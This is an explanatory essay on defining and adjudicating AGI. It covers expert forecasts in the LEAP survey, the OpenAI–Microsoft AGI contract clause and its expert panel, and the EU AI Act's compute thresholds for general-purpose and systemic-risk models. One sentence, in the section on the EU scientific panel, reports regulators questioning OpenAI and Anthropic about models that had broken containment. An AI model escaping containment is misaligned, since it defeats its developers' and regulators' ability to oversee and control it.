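The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists and others who work on AI. It also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists.

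The institute defined AGI for the panelists as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people learn to work with better tools.

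The word "every" makes this much more demanding than it may look. A system that beat the best lawyers, accountants and programmers but only 85% of court interpreters would not qualify. The cost condition could also exclude a very capable system. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 26 times as much per game as the human testers did, not counting the testers' bonuses. Those games aren't an occupation, but a similar ratio in office work would far exceed the limit.

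The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year for agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median of 2047. The 2050 median leaves out the 20% of cases in which the panel does not agree before 2100. If the experts' medians are combined as if they were one person's forecast, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

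That June, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI was February 2033. The experts' median is 17 years later, even though the Metaculus question requires a robot and the institute's definition leaves out physical work. The two groups may agree about how fast AI will improve, because they were predicting different things. The Metaculus forecasters were predicting when AI would pass four tests, while the experts were predicting when it would outperform people in every desk job at a reasonable price and a majority of experts would then say so.

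Because a panel makes the final decision, forecasting the outcome is different from forecasting what AI can do. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a qualifying system will exist by some date, an 80% chance that most panelists will have accepted it by then if it does, and a 5% chance that they will wrongly accept a system if none qualifies. She should put the chance of acceptance at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%. A colleague who agreed with her about the technology but expected the panel to be more cautious could reasonably say 35%.

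The two are easy to confuse. A footnote to the institute's own results describes the AGI question as a forecast of the year when a commercial system exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That description sets a higher standard than the 90th percentile, covers fewer tasks than a rule about every occupation, and doesn't mention the panel.

An earlier LEAP question caused more serious confusion. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But if every panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario, the probability that most of the panel will choose it is zero, not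 23%. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism, which *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out in full. The 2026 question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a majority.

Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked a looser question in autumn 2023, which was whether there would be "scientific consensus" by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 experts and analysts who answered, 45% thought it likely, 49% thought it unlikely and 6% didn't know. The 45% is a share of respondents, not a probability of consensus. Respondents could also say "unlikely" because they expected AI to stall, or because they expected it to do nearly everything people can but thought that philosophers and computer scientists would never agree on what to call it. And the question didn't say how much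 agreement makes a consensus. If 60% of LEAP panelists accepted that AGI existed, that would settle the institute's question, but few people would call it a consensus.

### Choosing between tests and panels

The main advantage of written tests is that forecasters know what they are predicting. The Manifold question about the end of 2025 required "industry experts" to agree that weak AGI had arrived. One person refused to bet because he thought such experts were biased, and he wanted a definition instead.

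Fixed tests can give the wrong answer in either direction. The question could stay open even after a system could do most office work, because nobody had tested it on an old Atari game. Another system could settle the question by completing all four tasks, yet be unable to manage a week-long project. Metaculus allows some flexibility by accepting a "comparable" data set or a "sufficiently similar" demonstration. This makes a wrong answer less likely, but it also gives the judges more discretion, so forecasters have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology.

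A panel can ignore an obsolete test and notice a weakness that nobody thought of in 2020. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, while its AGI question runs until 2100. Unless the institute extends the survey, no panel will exist to vote in 2050. If it does extend it, most voters will probably be new, and they may have a different idea of what a capable machine is. The written definition should limit this drift. But nobody has measured how well the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 performed in every non-physical occupation, so panelists in 2050 would have to compare the machine with their impression of people who had mostly retired.

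Panels can also split, especially one like LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents as a way to map the full spectrum of experts' views. A 51% to 49% vote still produces an answer, but a few changes of membership could reverse it. The voters might also be the people who made the forecasts, and someone who had publicly predicted AGI in 2070 would have a reason to vote no in 2045. The temptation is minor when only a forecasting record is at stake, but much larger when an expert panel's verdict affects a commercial contract, as it could under the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

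## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

From July 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were set to end when OpenAI attained AGI. A declaration that this had happened would have shifted a great deal of money between the two companies, so they kept renegotiating who could make it and what it would change. They eventually replaced the AGI threshold with calendar dates.

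### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and got a commercial licence to its technology in return. Unusually, the licence was limited to technology that came before AGI. Willison (2026) records in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI announced it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The 36-page contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in a 2026 trial. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

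OpenAI also said that the board of its nonprofit parent, which then had six members, "determines when we've attained AGI", in a passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*. A system that the board judged to be AGI would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to OpenAI's wording as quoted by VentureBeat. Microsoft would have lost access to that system but kept the earlier models, so the clause was narrower than Willison suggests when he describes it as making Microsoft's rights null and void. The earlier models would still have lost much of their value once OpenAI could sell something far better through another company.

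Excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence fitted OpenAI's structure. The for-profit arm had a legal duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission, so investors could make money from products developed on the way to AGI without getting control of AGI itself. For that purpose, it made sense to let the nonprofit's directors decide when AGI had been reached, much as trustees decide when a condition in a trust has been met. But the same directors oversaw a business that would gain from ending the licence. Siegler, a technology columnist, calls this a "huge conflict of interest", even though the board was supposed to consult Microsoft.

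Microsoft had no seat on that board. In November 2023, four directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and Microsoft heard about it 10 to 15 minutes before he did, according to GeekWire, a Seattle news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents. A board that gave OpenAI's largest investor so little warning might also have declared AGI at short notice. But within days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and his colleagues were vetting candidates for a new board by text message. GeekWire compares their influence to a "shadow veto". Microsoft therefore had some say over who would hold the power to end its licence, although the contract gave it none.

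### Musk's request for a ruling

On 29 February 2024, Musk (2024) filed a complaint in the Superior Court of California in San Francisco against OpenAI, which he had helped found. According to Fortune (2024), he claimed that OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement" by giving Microsoft the first AGI, GPT-4. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and is therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

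A court would have had some advantages over OpenAI's board. It had no stake in the licence, it could hear experts from both sides, and a higher court could review its decision. But it would still have had to decide whether GPT-4 outperformed people at most economically valuable work, when nobody had tested the model on most work. GPT-4 would also have been hard to call "highly autonomous", since it mainly answered prompts. Musk also had interests of his own, and according to Fortune, Altman feared that the suit was a ruse to get at OpenAI's proprietary technology.

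OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", and Musk withdrew it in June 2024 before the court had ruled on his request. He brought a second suit later that year, and LawInc's *Musk vs. Altman* lists the possibility that OpenAI's latest systems were AGI among the issues at stake. By early 2026, when GeekWire described the case, his main accusation was that OpenAI and Altman had abandoned the nonprofit mission. He was seeking up to $134 billion in damages.

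### The reported profit test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a more concrete test for AGI. As Willison quotes the report, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The agreement was not public, and The Information based its account on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

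The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the report's $100 billion profit requirement as an addition to the older definition of AGI, but many people took the report to mean that the companies had defined AGI as that profit alone. If profit were the only condition, a narrow system that was extremely good at placing advertisements could count as AGI. It would not count, however much it earned, if it also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

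It also matters whether OpenAI had to earn the money or only show that its systems *could* earn it. Accountants can check past profits, but the ability to make $100 billion is a forecast, and the two companies would have had good reason to forecast differently. OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test based on actual profits was many years from being met. A test based on ability could have led to a dispute much sooner. In January 2023, according to GeekWire's account of the later trial, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. The memo made no finding about any AI system, but it shows that sums of this size were part of ordinary business planning.

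The profit test is a poor measure of intelligence but quite a sensible commercial term. It resembles a loan in which the lender's claim ends once the borrower can repay. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could provide the large returns that investors had been promised. In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap on investors' profits was "larger than 90% of public companies". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

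If the report is right, OpenAI and Microsoft had already made the definition that Musk relied on in his 2024 request stricter. A judge who agreed with him that GPT-4 met the charter's wording would still have had to decide whether it could earn about $100 billion.

### Bargaining with a declaration

By 2025 each company could block something the other wanted. OpenAI planned to replace its capped-profit business with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Microsoft could stop it. GeekWire found that major decisions needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the partnership's money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. A Microsoft executive testified that these approval rights covered the planned change.

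OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. Windows Central reported that its executives were discussing a declaration based on a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer. Such a declaration should have failed under the 2019 definition, because programming is only a small part of economically valuable work. Even if a good enough programmer can write software to do most other jobs, as a supporter could have argued, the system does only one kind of work until it has written that software. Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for bad faith, but the case might have taken years, during which OpenAI could have been selling the disputed system elsewhere.

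The two sides also disagreed about how close AGI was. According to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Even without a declaration, the possibility of one gave OpenAI leverage in the negotiations over its restructuring.

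### What depended on the expert panel

The companies reached a settlement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported the restructuring and ended up with about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The table compares these terms with those that replaced them six months later.

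| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's IP rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
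| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to build AGI | Until someone declared AGI | Not mentioned |

The first row shows a larger change than the creation of the panel. The original terms excluded only AGI from Microsoft's licence. From October 2025 the licence included AGI, with unspecified "safety guardrails", so a verdict that AGI had been reached would no longer have kept the technology from Microsoft. It would mainly have affected exclusivity, research methods and money.

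The announcement used different words for the event that would end each right or restriction. Some rights ended when the panel "verifies" AGI, the computing limits applied only before AGI was "declared", and exclusivity lasted "until" AGI. The full contract may have treated these as the same moment. If it didn't, OpenAI could have released Microsoft from the computing limits by declaring AGI, then failed to convince the panel.

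### Who wanted an early verdict

OpenAI had the stronger reason to want an early verdict. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue. At a hypothetical revenue of $50 billion a year, each year's delay would have cost OpenAI $10 billion. Microsoft would have lost those payments after a verdict. Its 27% stake would have given it an indirect share of OpenAI's savings, worth about $2.7 billion, but it would still have been more than $7 billion a year worse off.

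OpenAI also had reasons to be careful about declaring AGI. A declaration would have lifted the computing limits on Microsoft, which had just gained the right to pursue AGI on its own or with other companies. If the panel had rejected the declaration, OpenAI would have looked foolish or dishonest, and a later one would have been harder to believe.

The panel had no announced power to act before OpenAI declared AGI. It could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it would have nothing to verify if OpenAI waited too long or never declared it. This suited Microsoft, which was worried about a premature declaration, as Fortune (2025) reported. It would have been less useful to anyone worried that OpenAI might keep quiet about a system that was AGI.

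### What outside experts could have corrected

The companies said they would appoint the experts but didn't name them or publish the criteria, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they shared neither a definition of AGI nor a timeline. A few months earlier, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", which The Decoder pointed out when it criticized how much money now depended on AGI.

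Experts without agreed criteria could still have corrected some mistakes. If OpenAI claimed that a system could run projects for a month without help, the experts could have tested it on a month-long project. They could also have rejected a declaration based on a coding agent, because programming alone doesn't amount to "most economically valuable work" on any reasonable reading. If they had no financial interest in the verdict, they would have had no reason to prefer an early or a late one, but outsiders couldn't check for such interests without knowing the experts' names.

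Harder cases would have depended on how the experts understood the definition. Suppose a system outperforms people in occupations that account for 60% of wages but only 40% of jobs. It does most economically valuable work if the panel counts by wages, but not if it counts by jobs. Both sides could accept every test result and still disagree, and the verdict would depend on which experts the companies had appointed. Each company would have good reason to fight over appointments, and OpenAI would have reason to wait until it liked the panel.

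The panel is easier to defend than its critics suggest. In February 2026 the companies referred to a "contractual definition of AGI" in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026), so the panel may have had detailed instructions that the public couldn't read. Two companies don't need the public's agreement to settle a dispute between themselves, and private arbitrators often work from confidential contracts. However, outsiders couldn't tell whether the definition still included the reported profit requirement.

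Judges and arbitrators also apply vague standards routinely. A contract can require a builder to do work of reasonable quality without listing every possible defect. Precise criteria might have made things worse, because OpenAI could have trained a system to meet them. But a judge in a building dispute can rely on earlier cases and the customs of the trade. Nobody had ever ruled on AGI, so the first panel would have had to invent the standard as well as apply it.

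Siegler thought the panel's lack of a definition was a problem, but still preferred the panel to a decision by OpenAI's board. TechRadar also stressed that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unilaterally. The arrangement could have been useful even if the panel never met, because it made OpenAI's threat to declare AGI on weak evidence much less credible. A wrong verdict would also do less harm because the companies had guaranteed Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. When people are likely to dispute a decision, reducing what depends on it may help more than finding better judges.

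### Why dates replaced the threshold

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that didn't mention AGI or the panel. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, took this phrase to mean the clause was gone.

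The companies said they wanted to simplify their partnership and make it more flexible, certain and predictable, but didn't say that the AGI clause had been the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a more specific explanation from The Information, that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, Microsoft was concerned that this might break their contract, and Altman and Nadella personally negotiated a settlement. Directions on Microsoft adds that Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action.

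*OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in The Daily Star, blames the clause itself, which it describes as neither concrete nor easy to observe. It asks what "most people" means in the definition, but the contract refers to most *work* and doesn't say how many people a system has to outperform. Its better questions are whether anyone can measure a system's economic value before companies use it, and what happens if laws or ethical concerns slow that use. For example, courts might refuse filings from a system that could do most legal work. The column also notes the enormous cost of training and running AI models, which gives investors a reason to want to know when OpenAI's obligations will end.

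Disagreement about when AGI would arrive could have made the clause attractive to both companies, so it can't by itself explain why they dropped it. Suppose OpenAI is paying Microsoft $10 billion a year, and OpenAI expects a verdict in two years while Microsoft expects one in ten. Under the clause, OpenAI expects to pay $20 billion and Microsoft expects to receive $100 billion. Both would prefer this to a fixed term of five years and $50 billion. If Microsoft was as sceptical in 2019 as Nadella was later, giving up its rights to AGI may have seemed a small concession, while OpenAI thought it was keeping something extremely valuable. The Wall Street Journal gave a different reason, according to Windows Central: some Microsoft executives had doubts about the clause but accepted it because the company was behind in AI.

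A bet like this works only if both sides trust how it will be settled. With no agreed test, the winner might have had to spend years in court to collect. That risk grew with the payments and also affected Amazon and other companies that wanted to do business with OpenAI. The end of 2030 is a much easier condition to settle because nobody will dispute whether it has passed.

The dates were also part of a larger exchange. OpenAI could now sell through any cloud provider, and it got a cap on its payments to Microsoft and a date when they would stop even if AGI never arrived. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, but it no longer had to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure, and an AGI verdict could no longer cut off the payments it received from OpenAI. Neither company negotiated over the clause separately, so it is hard to say how much either would have given up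 just to remove it.

In 2019 OpenAI promised to keep AGI outside its commercial licence, whenever AGI arrived. Fixed dates can't guarantee that. Under the 2026 terms, if OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that everyone accepts as AGI, Microsoft will have a licence to use it for at least another four years.

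## The European Union's legal line for general-purpose AI

OpenAI and Microsoft could remove AGI from their contract when they no longer wanted it there, but developers can't negotiate an exemption from the European Union's AI Act. The Act puts duties on any company that supplies a "general-purpose AI model" in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also sets a second, higher line for general-purpose models that might pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces both. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate developers, order them to make changes and fine them, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

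### A much lower bar than AGI

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from Article 3(63) of the Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must also be able to build the model into a variety of products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so a laboratory's most capable model may not count while it stays inside the laboratory.

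This bar is far lower than the one for AGI. The definition doesn't compare the model with people, and "a wide range" of tasks is much less than "most" of them. A model that could summarise articles, translate letters and write simple programs might qualify even if it did all three worse than a trained person and couldn't plan a week's work. GPT-4 would easily qualify, although it fell far short of AGI on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

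The low bar suits the law's purpose, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know the model's limits long before such models can replace most workers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give those companies the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation.

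The definition is still hard to apply because it doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, or how well a model must do them to be competent. The Commission thought a precise list of the required tasks and abilities wasn't feasible, because general-purpose models vary so much. It also wanted a test that small companies could apply easily, so it looked for something simpler to measure.

### The 10²³ criterion

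The Commission chose the amount of arithmetic used to train a model as its measure. Under its guidelines, a developer should expect a model to count as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication.

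For many language models, developers can estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

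Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the Commission's figure of 10²³. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on the same text takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the Commission's line at about 1.1 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a phone. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at this level of compute and 126 more that might reach it, though hardly anyone regarded all 201 as AGI.

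The Commission based the figure on a recital, one of the explanatory passages that accompany the Act. The recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size, and its estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. One of the eight has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the Commission's figure. Another has only 600 million but is above it, because its developer used about eleven times as much training text as the first model's developer did. The recital's parameter test and the Commission's compute test therefore conflict on these two models.

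One of the eight, an image model, is almost exactly on the line. The Commission used the developer's record of 200,000 hours of chip time and assumed that the chips ran at half their top speed, which gives 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. At 45% of top speed, the total would be 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the line.

*EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, shows that the Commission raised its proposed threshold tenfold, from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. The Commission explained that several models it had first looked at were research projects by universities or non-profits, which it thought unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It changed the threshold because of whom it wanted to regulate, without having learned anything new about generality. A model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP was above the proposed threshold and is below the final one, although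 the range of tasks it can do stayed the same.

### Large models that still count as narrow

The Commission's condition about output is meant to help show how many kinds of task a model can do, which compute alone can't show. The Commission argues that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. It also includes models that make images or videos from text because they can produce a wide variety of content, though it accepts that their abilities are typically narrower than those of language models.

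Even with both conditions, the criterion often gives the wrong answer, as the Commission's examples show. All the models in the table took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the criterion's threshold. For each "No" in the last column, the Commission assumes that the model can competently do only a small set of tasks.

| What the developer trained the model on or for | Meets the criterion | General-purpose |
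|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text from the internet and elsewhere | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribing speech | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | Yes | No |
| Making music from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Making sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | No | No |

The Commission also gives the examples of a model that sharpens images and one that fills in damaged parts of images. It reasons that both meet the criterion because they can generate images, although the criterion mentions only images made from text. It still treats both as narrow if they can do nothing else competently.

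The definition takes precedence over the criterion when the two conflict. A speech transcriber trained with ten times the required compute is not general-purpose if all that training only made it better at transcription. A model below 10²³ is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission thus treats generality as a fact about the model and the compute figure as a convenient way to estimate it. But the boundary of generality is vague, and someone will have to decide the borderline cases. For example, more compute figures won't settle whether transcribing, translating and summarising speech, which are three related tasks, count as a wide range.

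The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A developer who used 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model could argue in court that the model was narrow. The judges would then have to interpret the Act's phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" for themselves.

The Commission decided that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For the model with 10 billion parameters, that means more than 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. The Commission sensibly wanted to spare the many companies that make small adjustments. But much less training can also add a new skill to a model, so the threshold is a better guide to the size of a company's investment than to how far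 the model's abilities have changed.

### The 10²⁵ line for systemic risk

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have additional duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it poses. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The open-source exemptions don't apply to these models.

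A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition compares a model with other AI models, whereas most definitions of AGI compare AI with people. The Commission accepts that the required level will therefore change as the best models improve. A model could be among the most advanced in 2025 and well behind them in 2027 without losing any abilities.

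Applying this definition directly would require deciding how many models count as the most advanced. The Act avoids this, at least at first, by using compute again. Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model with 300 billion parameters is above this line, at 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the one with 10 billion is far below it. With 15 trillion training tokens, the line falls at about 111 billion parameters.

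The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For 405 billion parameters, the formula gives that total at about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the example with 300 billion parameters is close to the scale of a real model.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Developers usually have to reserve chips months ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. They must report the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.7 × 10²⁵, even though the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith could really be using 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the line. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side. A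 developer whose estimate is below the line therefore has to keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life.

### Arguing with the presumption

The presumption mainly means that the developer has to produce the evidence. Under Article 52, which the European Commission's *Article 52* reproduces, a developer can send arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the model with 300 billion parameters performs badly because much of its training text was of low quality, its developer could submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is well behind the leading ones. The Commission strongly advises developers to add details of the model's design, training data and expected use of tools.

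The developer must present arguments strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. It can't get out of the class by promising good safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a model's risks, not as proof that there are none. The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the developer is told of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject them, the developer can first see a draft of the decision and respond.

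The Commission can also add a model to the class by designating it, even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists some of the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute and the types of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of businesses and individuals using it. The annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a passing score, so two officials could agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether to designate it.

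Unlike the other criteria, the number of users doesn't measure ability. A fault in a mediocre model that 50,000 companies rely on could do more harm than the same fault in a highly capable model that few people use. Counting users therefore makes sense in a law about risk, but a model doesn't become more general when more people use it. The Commission's research centre has published an outside study of this criterion, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025).

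A scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". Unlike the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned, it doesn't have to wait for a developer to make a claim. It has 60 members with two-year terms, and its remit includes classifying models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The Commission appointed the members in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by that meeting, on 23 November, members had contributed to the questions that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken containment. It also describes the panel's plans to work on evaluations and several types of risk, but mentions no alert about a particular model.

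A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reconsider it after six months, but must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, leaving out confidential information. The status is much more like a driving licence than like Jensen Huang's post about AGI, because an authorised body confers it, the consequences are known in advance, and the people affected can challenge it.

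### Compute as a stand-in for ability

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and ability, but considers it the most suitable one at present, partly because it is convenient. It combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and developers can estimate it without agreeing on a set of tests. They can use the formula or multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it reaches.

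A stronger argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. As Recital 111 notes, people may not discover everything a model can do until it is on the market, so a law that waited for complete test results would often apply too late. Compute is also harder to manipulate in one respect. If the duties depended on a test score, a developer that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to make its model do badly on the test. To avoid a compute threshold honestly, it has to train the model less or get the same ability from less training.

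*GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* objects that an efficient model below the line could have more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just above it, and this is the main weakness of the measure. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026. That is a quarter of the threshold, but the model could do just as much harm. The Commission could still designate it, but only after someone noticed it.

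The rules for counting compute leave another gap. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, and the Commission doesn't require them to count the compute used to train the larger model. They do have to count the compute used to generate private training text, including any text they discard, but this can be small. If the model with 300 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens for a smaller model to learn from, that takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 2% of the compute used to train the larger model. The small model could gain many of the larger model's abilities and remain far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

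Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements from giving a finished model better tools, a better memory or more time to think. It does include further training by the same developer, even after release. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with its harness and reasoning effort, although its training compute was the same. A test of the trained model's own skill, such as how well it predicts text, would detect better training methods but could also miss the effects of a new harness.

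### Which way to move the figure

The Act's drafters expected the 10²⁵ figure to become outdated. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold", and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which is secondary law that can change non-essential parts of a statute. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended parts of the AI Act in 2026, doesn't seem to have changed these rules. The Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still has the 10²⁵ figure and marks no changes to Article 51 or Article 52.

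In February 2026, an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

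Researchers can measure how quickly training methods improve, but whether the compute threshold should then go up or down depends on its purpose, which the Commission has to decide. If the aim is to catch every model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach that level of ability with less compute. There is a case for raising it if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, because a model at 2 × 10²⁵ may now be far from the best. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours singling out the most advanced models, but its concern with public health and safety also gives regulators a reason to care about catching every dangerous one.

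California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross California's line. The model with 300 billion parameters is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law but doesn't count as a "frontier model" under the California law.

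## OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits on model capability

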